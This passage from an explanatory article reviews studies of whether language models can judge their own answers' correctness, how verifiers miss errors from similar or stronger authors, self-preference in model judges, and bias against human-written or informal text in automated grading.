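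Hiding the answer removes most of that advantage. Suppose the right option is B and Qwen can work that out. If Qwen is shown that Llama chose C, it can mark the answer wrong. If Llama's choice is hidden, Qwen can't infer from B being right whether Llama chose it. Both predictors then have to estimate how likely Llama is to get this kind of question right, and both have learned from the same marked examples. If Llama's internal state held a useful signal about its coming answer, Llama should predict better than Qwen, but its predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

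Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right and a predictor that always said "yes" would also score about 78%. The AUROCs (0.747 and 0.753) are more informative. They show that both predictors learned something, and about the same amount.

The results for Qwen's answers are a little less clear, because Qwen's AUROC was 0.03 higher than Llama's when the answers were hidden. Qwen may have some private information about its own answers, or it may be slightly better at judging how hard a question is, which it can do without seeing the answer. Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to explain so small a difference.

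Training might also have removed any ability the models initially had to judge their own answers. To check, the researchers had five smaller models score their own and one another's answers without additional training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models' answers. On Mistral-7B's answers, it had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for Mistral-7B itself. Qwen3-8B's AUROC was lowest on its own answers, at 0.79. This may be partly because it was too confident in its own wrong answers, since *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that models state 0.044 more confidence in their own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question.

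These results mean that, for a developer choosing a verifier, a model's knowledge of the subject matters more than whether it wrote the answer. In a further test, models were trained to predict whether an answer was correct and could see the answer. Gemma3-4B predicted the correctness of its own answers with 69% accuracy, while the larger Gemma3-27B predicted the correctness of Gemma3-4B's answers with 83% accuracy.

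### Learning from eight models' marks

If the author has no special advantage in judging its own answers, one verifier can serve many authors and learn from all their mistakes. The researchers call a model that learns from marked answers a correctness model. They built a specialist for each author by training Qwen3-8B on that author's marked answers alone. They trained another copy, the generalized correctness model, on the combined marked answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each of its roughly 80,000 training examples contains the author's name, the question, the full answer and, at the end, a "yes" or "no" mark. They trained this model to predict only the mark. No training set contains any of the test questions.

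The table compares both kinds with the untrained author's own P(True). The eight training models include Llama3-70B but not the other two authors.

| Author | Source of score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Author's P(True) | 79.8% | 0.200 | 0.58 |
| Llama3-70B | Specialist | 80.4% | 0.029 | 0.80 |
| Llama3-70B | Generalized model | 82.2% | 0.025 | 0.85 |
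| Phi-3-mini (unseen) | Author's P(True) | 68.2% | 0.042 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3-mini (unseen) | Specialist | 78.7% | 0.026 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3-mini (unseen) | Generalized model | 80.0% | 0.017 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B (unseen) | Author's P(True) | 87.0% | 0.074 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B (unseen) | Specialist | 87.3% | 0.022 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B (unseen) | Generalized model | 87.1% | 0.029 | 0.88 |

The generalized model was trained without any answers from Phi-3-mini, yet it ranked them better than a specialist trained on thousands of them. Its lead over P(True) is very large for Llama3-70B and very small for Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model that was already good at ranking its own answers.

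The comparison with P(True) isn't a clean test of self-knowledge, because only one of the two methods was trained. In a fairer comparison, Qwen3-8B was trained to predict whether its own answers were correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.835 when trained only on its own marked answers, and 0.867 when trained on the other seven models' answers as well. The generalized model, trained on all eight models' answers, had eight times as many training examples as a specialist trained on one model's. On Llama3.1-8B's answers, a specialist trained until it stopped improving still scored lower than the generalized model (0.894 against 0.912), though it had only one model's answers to learn from.

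Much of what the generalized model learns is ordinary knowledge about questions and answers. Its AUROC on Llama3.1-8B's answers was 0.78 when it was given only the question, 0.85 when the letter of the chosen option was added, and 0.89 when the full written answer was added. The wording of an answer therefore carries information that the chosen option doesn't. The name of the model that wrote the answer matters less. When the generalized model was given only the question and the letter, removing the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% and AUROC by only 0.005.

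The skill transferred less well to new questions. When the researchers tested the generalized model, trained on MMLU, on TriviaQA, it ranked the answers as well as a specialist trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of about 0.90 for both, but its calibration error was 0.105 against the specialist's 0.023. They then recalibrated its scores using 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 marked answers, judging by the dataset's size. This cut the error to 0.031 and raised accuracy from 82.8% to 84.4%, the same as the specialist's. A developer who moves a correctness model to a new subject will probably need newly marked answers from that subject before treating its scores as probabilities.

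The researchers also used a record without training, by putting five similar past questions, with the author's answers and marks, into Qwen3-32B's prompt. Its AUROC on Gemma3-27B's answers rose from 0.73 to 0.80, and its calibration error fell from 0.166 to 0.119. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve with the same examples.

### Looking for private information inside the model

A possible weakness in the case against private information is that models of a similar size tend to get the same questions right. If Llama had a private signal that it was about to fail a question, Qwen might well have a signal that it would fail the same question. Qwen could then use its own signal to predict Llama's result, and neither model would appear to have an advantage in predicting its own results.

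In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal state after it read a question but before it wrote anything, and trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict from that state whether the same model or another one would answer correctly. Over the full test sets, probes on a model's own state did not consistently predict its correctness better than probes on another model's state, in agreement with *Generalized Correctness Models*. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so the researchers also looked only at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

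On these questions, a model's own state predicted its correctness better than another model's state did, for all three models on all three factual datasets. There was no such advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers of the network and grew in the later ones, which is consistent with the signal coming from the model retrieving a particular fact from memory. This may also explain the result in mathematics, since any model can judge the difficulty of a sum from the question, but whether a model remembers an obscure date depends on its own training.

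This is the best evidence that a model has private information about its own correctness, but the effect is modest. In a version with a fourth, larger model, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another set of factual questions. The three smaller models' own probes were still poor predictors on the disputed TriviaQA questions, with an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6, calculated from percentages that Ashuach and colleagues report.

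Choosing only disputed questions also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. A probe on Qwen's state learns to predict Llama's success partly from signs of Qwen's success. Those signs usually help, but on these questions Llama is right exactly when Qwen is wrong, so they push the probe toward the wrong prediction. The advantage of using a model's own state shows that some information is specific to each model, but probably overstates how much.

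Other work on internal states can be weaker evidence than it looks. Alves and Vermeersch's classifier on Gemma's internal states, for example, did better than one that read only text, but information inside a model isn't private if another model can work it out from the same text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a tiny Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It answered yes every time, although half were false. A probe on its internal state separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, so the model had computed far more than its answers showed. A probe on a different model, Phi-3.5, reached 0.99 on the same conclusions.

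In the more usual setting, where the model writes its own answer, Villuri and colleagues found that ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found the same problem in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, where simple classifiers given only the input matched models' reports on their own internal states.

### Predicting an answer is not the same as judging it

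The most striking results in favour of self-knowledge concern what a model will write, not whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as whether their next number would be odd or even if they were asked to continue the list "1, 4, 6". They trained Llama 70B on facts about its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% against 36.6%.

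A model could do this by starting to work out its answer internally and then reporting a property of the result. Singh and colleagues accept that this would count as privileged access, though not as a model monitoring its own states. Binder and colleagues explain in a footnote that correctness is different, because it depends on the facts as well as the answer, while whether an answer is even depends only on the answer. If a model wrongly believes that America entered the Second World War in 1942, it can predict perfectly that it will write "1942", but the same belief will lead it to judge that answer correct.

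A model can therefore predict its own words better than outsiders do and still have little or no advantage in predicting its own errors. Private information could still help it predict correctness indirectly, for instance if it could detect that it was about equally likely to answer with either of two dates. Binder and colleagues describe the results of an earlier test of this, on models of about GPT-3's ability, as mixed but generally positive. The small advantage on factual questions in Ashuach and colleagues' experiment may be the same effect.

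A model doesn't always predict even its own behaviour better than another model does. Binder and colleagues asked Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether hints or follow-up questions would change Llama's answers. Llama's accuracy was 74.5% and GPT-4o's was 76.5%. Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own and each other's behaviour, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting its own. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict its behaviour more than an explanation written by a different model that gave the same answer.

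In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, a task even further from judging whether an answer is right. Llama-3.1-8B did better than the unrelated Qwen3-8B, scoring 76 out of 100 to Qwen's 70. But a close relative, an older Llama of the same size, did just as well as Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 77.

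Private self-knowledge seems less useful to a model for predicting whether it is correct than for predicting other things about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 model configurations, including some from leading labs, behaved on nine tests and how much of each model's pattern the others shared. On the test of ability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, because mostly the same subjects were hard for all of them, so even complete self-knowledge would have added little. On some tests of conduct in long tasks, most of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model. For ability, the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's results (0.62) than the model's own prediction did (0.43).

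### An author with no marked record

All of these experiments used answers written by language models, so the results may not apply to human work. A correctness model can score answers from an unfamiliar language model partly because language models tend to get similar questions wrong. A support agent's mistakes may follow a different pattern. She might know the returns policy by heart but add up a refund incorrectly, and a verifier trained on graded answers from eight models would not have been trained to predict that.

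She also has no file of 10,000 marked answers. The verifier could manage without her name, since removing the name hurt performance only slightly on MMLU. But MMLU tests general knowledge, where a verifier can often identify a wrong answer because it has learned the right one. It hasn't learned the shop's returns policy, so unless it is given that policy or her record, it has little basis for judging her answers.

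The agent may also have the kind of private information that these experiments mostly failed to find in models. She may remember whether she looked the rule up, and nothing in the results for Llama and Qwen suggests otherwise. To use that information, a developer could have agents note where they found the rule when they send a reply. A reviewer can check a noted source but not a bare statement of confidence.

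## Which authors' mistakes does a verifier miss?

At a threshold of 0.8, the shop manager's verifier accepted 35% of the wrong replies. That false acceptance rate depends on who wrote the replies as well as on the verifier. If another supplier's chatbot answered the same questions, the verifier might accept far more of its mistakes, or far fewer. One reason is that a verifier tends to accept the kinds of mistakes it would make itself. Another is that good authors make mistakes that are harder to spot.

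### Authors that resemble the verifier

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied the likeness between a verifier and the model that wrote the answer in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including school mathematics, Sudoku and graduate-level science. Each verifier was given a problem and an answer, reasoned step by step, and then labelled the answer "correct" or "incorrect". The answers came from the verifier itself, from other models in its family (such as a smaller Llama3), or from other families.

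The researchers compared these pairings by verifier gain, which is how much more often the accepted answers are right than the author's answers in general:

gain = precision − author's accuracy

If a is the author's accuracy, TAR the true acceptance rate and FAR the false acceptance rate, then

precision = a × TAR / (a × TAR + (1 − a) × FAR).

In the manager's sample, precision was 80% and the author's accuracy was 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points. Suppose a second author also gets 60 of 100 replies right, and the verifier again accepts 56 of the right ones but accepts 28 of the 40 wrong ones instead of 14. Precision is then 56 out of 84, or 67%, and the gain falls to 7 points.

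Verifier gain also estimates the benefit of asking the author for new answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this on 144 pairings, with up to ten attempts per problem, and the predicted gains tracked the actual gains well. An auditor with one fixed answer can't ask again, but the gain still indicates how informative an acceptance is.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by other families. The contrast was sharpest for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which were among the best at solving the problems but gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other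 families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and the older Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can find, it will find few more when it verifies its own answers. It hasn't already checked another family's answers, so it can find more mistakes there. This explanation is plausible, but the phrase counts don't show that the models corrected anything.

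They also measured likeness directly by converting each model's solutions into lists of numbers that represent their content and comparing the lists. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from authors whose solutions resembled their own, and gained less. Results were similar when they measured likeness by the probability the verifier gave to the author's text, adjusted for how predictable that author was to verifiers in general. This is a reason for caution about the surprise-based scores described earlier, since a verifier may tend to miss mistakes by authors whose text it finds unsurprising.

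Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules without solving the puzzle, but checking a date or the shop's returns policy takes much the same knowledge as stating it.

However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of likeness. When a strong model checks itself, the author is also strong, whereas the other families include many weaker authors. A strong author also leaves less room for improvement. If it is right 95% of the time, a verifier can add at most 5 percentage points to accuracy. *Verification Mirage* (2026), an audit of answers about medical images, avoids both problems by looking only at wrong answers and adjusting for how readily verifiers in general accept each author's errors.

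### Skilled authors make fewer obvious mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models each write answers and check the answers of all 15. The questions covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about short texts. To compare authors fairly, the researchers measured false acceptance only on problems that every author had got wrong at least once.

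Verifiers accepted most correct answers regardless of who wrote them, but how often they caught wrong answers depended heavily on the author. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Similarity between the models may have contributed, since the verifier and Qwen3-32B are both Qwen models. But in all three subjects, nearly all the verifiers generally accepted more of the wrong answers from stronger authors.

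Weak authors often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A strong author may overlook a case near the start and then reason consistently from there, so the verifier has to think of the missing case itself to notice the mistake. Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for surface errors in the solutions and found fewer in those by stronger authors.

Suppose a weak and a strong author each answer 100 questions. A verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers from both, and has the two false acceptance rates above.

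| | Weak author | Strong author |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 80 |
| Correct answers accepted | 45 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 50 | about 17 of 20 |
| Precision | 74% | 81% |
| Verifier gain | 24 points | 1 point |

The strong author made far fewer mistakes than the weak one, but the verifier accepted about as many mistakes from each. The strong author's accepted answers are still more reliable, almost entirely because it was more accurate before any checking. Checking can therefore bring a weaker author close to a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters trailed the 27-billion-parameter version by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

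Later models show a similar pattern. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), three language models rated answers from seven authors, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Explanations from more accurate authors tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the difference came mainly from the wrong answers.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematical experts mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Claude was the weakest author, with only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct. As verifiers, all three models caught Claude's mistakes most easily. Gemini's mistakes were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions. An author's overall ability is therefore only a rough guide to how hard its mistakes are to catch.

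### When the verifier is weaker than the author

A developer auditing a supplier's chatbot with a small open model will often have a verifier weaker than the chatbot. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on the same solutions and found that the weaker ones marked almost every step as correct. The table shows five of these verifiers, with acceptance rates calculated from the averages in their paper.

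| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% |

An acceptance from Llama-3.3-70B is very weak evidence that a step is correct here, since about 60% of the steps it accepted were correct, compared with 58% of all steps. Its rejections are rare but more useful, because about four in five of the steps it rejected were wrong. A developer with a verifier like this should investigate the steps it rejects, but shouldn't treat the steps it accepts as checked.

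On hard questions, even a verifier's rejections can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often work out their own solution and compare it with the author's. If the verifier's solution is wrong, it may reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections included such an error in the verifier's own solution. The stronger the author is relative to the verifier, the more likely a disagreement between them is the verifier's mistake.

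A larger verifier doesn't always solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised the accuracy of the strongest authors by more than about 10 points. Factors other than size also matter, since gpt-oss-20B caught far more errors than the larger Llama. Moving gpt-oss-20B from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest helped a lot, whereas taking a majority vote over several quick verdicts barely helped.

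Pandit and colleagues also see some hope in the finding that, on most problems, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. This suggests that checking is easier than solving. But if a model gets 60% of its steps right, a verifier that accepts every step will also judge 60% of them correctly. The models therefore did better than blind acceptance, but their checking may still have been unreliable.

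### Favouring another company's proofs

A grader can also be biased towards authors outside its own model family. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), 11 models attempted the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times each. Human experts graded each full set of proofs out of 42. Three models then graded the same proofs, using the experts' marking scheme and a correct solution.

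Petrov and colleagues compared models' marks with human ones and report that OpenAI's o4-mini gave OpenAI models 41.3% more points. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1% more, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer.

The average scores support a somewhat different conclusion. The human experts gave the four OpenAI models an average of 4.8 points and the other seven 4.5, so the two groups were about equally good. The table shows how much higher each grader's average marks were than the human experts'.

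| Grader | Excess for OpenAI models | Excess for other models | Excess for its own proofs | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.5 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 11.6 (o1-pro) |
| o3-mini | 15.3 | 13.5 | 18.6 | 22.6 (QwQ) |
| Claude 3.7 | 16.0 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 19.8 (o1-pro) |

On these averages, o3-mini scored OpenAI models slightly more generously than others, which doesn't fit the reported 3.7% reduction. The appendix's formula for the percentages also gives the size of difference that chance could produce, rather than the observed difference. The claim that o3-mini marked down models from its own family is therefore unreliable.

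On average, Claude marked OpenAI models too generously. It overmarked o1-pro by more than its own answers, and o3-mini overmarked QwQ, a Qwen model, the most. With only six problems, these differences are imprecise, but they are hard to explain by a bias toward a model's own family.

Presentation is another possible cause. Petrov and colleagues found that o1-pro and o3-mini generally set out their proofs clearly, and they suspect that Grok 3 and Gemini's Flash-Thinking model lost points with o3-mini because their proofs were disorderly. They suggest that QwQ did well because its attempts were simple, although elsewhere they describe its solutions as often chaotic. The more serious problem for an auditor is that o3-mini and Claude gave high marks to proofs the experts considered almost worthless, and choosing a grader from a different company wouldn't have prevented that.

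### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

A model that prefers its own answers to a rival's may do so because they are better. To separate deserved self-preference from bias, a study needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told who wrote which. The researchers then looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

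When the strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because such cases are rare. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 disputes, and picks its own answer in 94 of those and in four of the five where it is wrong. It is then right in about 96% of the cases where it prefers its own answer, even though it misses four of its five mistakes.

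Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to stick with their own answer when it was wrong. This could be bias, or the question may have been too hard for the judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, it didn't choose its own answer because it had written it.

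On 50 MMLU comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% of being the better choice, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Authorship might explain only the 19-point difference. Over 37,448 comparisons, covering several earlier experiments, only 10.4% of the apparent bias remained after controlling for how the judge scored other models' wrong answers. Some models, including the larger Qwen2.5 ones, kept a clear preference for their own answers, while others had none or leaned slightly the other way.

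The control shows that authorship explains few of the bad verdicts, but they are still a problem for an auditor. A judge that can't answer a question will often prefer a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Asking the judge to reason first may help. Chen and colleagues found that it did, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with the control in place.

Many tasks have no answer key, which makes it harder to tell whether a judge's preference for its own answers is deserved. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how different judges ranked the same answer, because if a model's answers are better, the other judges should rank them highly too. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors,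 and each model ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing the models' names.

All eight models placed their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The rankings imply that GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges put them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above its rivals' 99% of the time, but most of that was deserved by the other judges' standards, since they placed its answers at about 2.0. It placed its answers 0.97 places higher than they did, which is close to the maximum possible because no answer can rank higher than first.

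This method can show that a model disagrees with the other judges about its own answers, but not which is right. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers may have had merits that the other judges missed. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues reported their results. The rankings also covered usefulness and completeness as well as accuracy.

The result also depends on whether judges rank answers or score them. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. It evidently scored answers strictly in general, but its own less so. A developer who compared only its scores with other judges' would have concluded that it was biased against its own answers.

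## Does a human-written answer get the same score as a machine-written one?

Language models wrote most of the answers in the experiments described so far. Suppose the shop wants to compare its chatbot with its support agent, and both give the right rule for the headphones. The chatbot writes, "You can return them within 30 days of delivery." The agent writes, "Yep, 30 days from when they turned up." The replies are equally correct, so they should get the same score for correctness. But the agent's score may be lower because her wording is less predictable or less formal. It may also go up or down if the prompt tells the verifier that a person wrote the reply.

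Whether a lower score is a mistake depends on what is being graded. The manager may want to mark the agent down for "Yep" if she is grading customer service, but not if she is checking whether customers get the right rule. Most research on how models score human writing is about the quality of essays, stories or product descriptions, and much less of it is about correctness.

### Unfamiliar wording

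Perplexity directly penalises the agent because it measures how well the verifier predicts her words. Suppose each reply is ten tokens long and the verifier is given the shop's policy.

| Reply | Correct? | Verifier's probabilities for the ten tokens | 1/perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can return them within 30 days of delivery. | Yes | 0.8 for each | 0.80 |
| Yep, 30 days from when they turned up. | Yes | 0.8 for six, 0.1 for four | 0.35 |
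| You can return them within 14 days of delivery. | No | 0.8 for nine, 0.05 for "14" | 0.61 |

The verifier detects the mistake in the third reply, giving "14" a probability of only 0.05. But one very unlikely token lowers the average less than four fairly unlikely ones, so the wrong reply scores higher than the agent's correct one.

Asking the verifier for a verdict or a rating should avoid this, but predictable wording seems to raise ratings too. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared ratings by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with human ones and found that both models overrated sentences they gave a high probability and underrated those they gave a low one. In the paper's illustration, a correct but unusually worded sentence gets 3 out of 5 for how well it covers the supplied data, while a more predictable one gets 5. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent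 and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found a similar preference for low-perplexity text in ratings of summaries. According to *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), models favour such text whether or not they wrote it.

If that is right, human authors are at a disadvantage even when the verifier has no particular preference for its own answers. *G-Eval* (2023) found an early sign of this when it had GPT-4 rate news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5 that people had already compared. GPT-4 rated the human summaries higher when people preferred them than when people didn't, so its ratings reflected some of the same differences in quality. But even where people preferred the human summaries, GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's higher on average.

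However, the human preferences weren't a reliable standard, because agreement between the people comparing the summaries was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *G-Eval* suggests that either this low agreement or a bias towards machine-written text could explain the result.

A larger experiment gives stronger evidence of the bias. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reported that GPT models choosing between human and machine descriptions mostly chose the machine ones. In a later version, five models described products, research papers and films, then chose between each description and a person's. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Averaged over all the pairings, the models chose the machine-written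 text 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films.

The models favoured their own text over text by the other four by only 1.9 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. A shop therefore can't expect the comparison to be fair to its agent just because its verifier and chatbot come from different companies.

These choices are a matter of taste, and the machine-written descriptions may have been better in ways that people didn't value. A more direct test is to keep the content and change only the wording. *LLM-REVal* (2025) had a language model rephrase parts of human-written research papers, one paragraph at a time. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average score from model reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that rise could be deserved, since clear writing is part of a good paper.

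With stories, the gap can be much larger. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges found stories by people and by models about equally good on most measures. A model judge, which also didn't know who had written them, gave every machine-written story a perfect score on measures including originality.

Models don't always prefer machine-written text, though. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, and a matching version of each written by GPT-4. Thirteen models were shown the passages without author labels and chose which better fitted a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. They chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time, so they had no overall preference. People chose it 55.3% of the time. The task called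 for unusual wording, which may have removed the usual advantage of predictable text. The models may also have been trained on Queneau's well-known book.

### Informal and non-native writing

The agent's "Yep" is informal as well as hard to predict, and a verifier might mark it down for its informality alone. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of a non-native speaker, while trying to keep the content the same. One informal mathematics answer ended, "divide by 2 and boom x = 4".

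Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded every answer on a scale of 1 to 10. The prompt told them to grade only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

| Change to the essay | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

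The models clearly marked essays down for style even though the prompt told them not to, so those deductions were errors. It's less clear that they would be wrong without that instruction. An essay's wording is part of its argument, and it's hard to make an essay much more casual without changing how persuasive it is. A teacher in an ordinary writing course might deduct points for the same changes.

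The penalties were small in mathematics and programming, where the results are closer to a test of correctness. Only one of the 12 combinations of model, subject and style showed a statistically significant penalty, a loss of 0.40 points when Qwen graded mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. With 12 tests, one such result could easily be chance.

But the mathematics result is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. Both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, whatever their style, and these marks had almost no correlation with the researchers' own. With most marks close to 10, there was little variation in which a bias could appear, a problem known as a ceiling effect. The answers were also all good, so the experiment doesn't show whether polished wording helps a wrong answer pass. It also doesn't show what happens when an answer's correctness is hard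 for a verifier to judge, which is when style seems most likely to affect the decision.

Jadhav and colleagues made up their answers, and real students may write differently. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested open models on nearly 40,000 real student essays. On essays by people learning English, with separate marks for grammar, vocabulary and so on, the best model's marks averaged 0.66 points below the human ones on a five-point scale. When the same model had the full marking guide, its overall marks for essays by American schoolchildren were only 0.05 points below the human ones on a six-point scale. The models were especially harsh on grammar and conventions such as punctuation. Penalizing poor grammar is legitimate when the mark measures grammar, but the models penalized it more than the human raters did.

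Kucia and colleagues found that a small set of human-marked essays was often enough to detect this harshness, and they suggest correcting the marks by a fixed amount. That works if the verifier marks everyone down by the same amount. If it marks down only informal replies, adding the same amount to every score leaves the chatbot just as far ahead of the agent, so the manager would need to check the agent's replies and the chatbot's separately.

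University assignments give a better idea of how newer models treat ordinary human work. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) collected 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. They used 153 to choose prompts and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the other 608. They measured agreement with the official marks using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaging the three models' marks gave the best result at each university, with a kappa of 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan.

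The official marks aren't an exact standard either. In earlier studies of comparable work, correlations between human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model's correlation with the official marks was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) but below it at the other two universities (about 0.43 to 0.46).

The university the work came from and measurable features of the text, such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and length, together explained 38.5% of the variation in the averaged machine marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Averaging makes marks easier to predict by removing noise, but the same factors still explained between 32% and 36.5% of the variation in each model's marks alone. Work with more complex sentences tended to get higher machine marks, but sentence complexity had no detectable relation to human marks.

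Unlike Jadhav and colleagues, Corsi and colleagues found no penalty for informality. Their two measures of conversational and informal style didn't reliably predict the machine marks. Undergraduates rarely write very informally in assignments, so there may have been too little informality to penalise. The newer models may also penalise it less.

The models' largest errors came instead from giving most assignments marks near the middle of the scale, so that a 10-point difference in human marks became a difference of only about 3 points. They marked work that humans put below 50 about 12 points too high, and first-class work (70 or above) about 12 points too low. With no chatbot assignments for comparison, we can't conclude that the best students lost marks for writing like people. Some of them may also have had help from AI, since Corsi and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of UK undergraduates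 said they had used generative AI in preparing assessed work.

All these marks mix correctness with quality. A law exam with an official answer guide comes closer to a test of correctness. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 the guide and typed copies of three handwritten scripts from the Brazilian bar exam. The pass mark is 6 out of 10.

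| Exam | Human examiners | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 |
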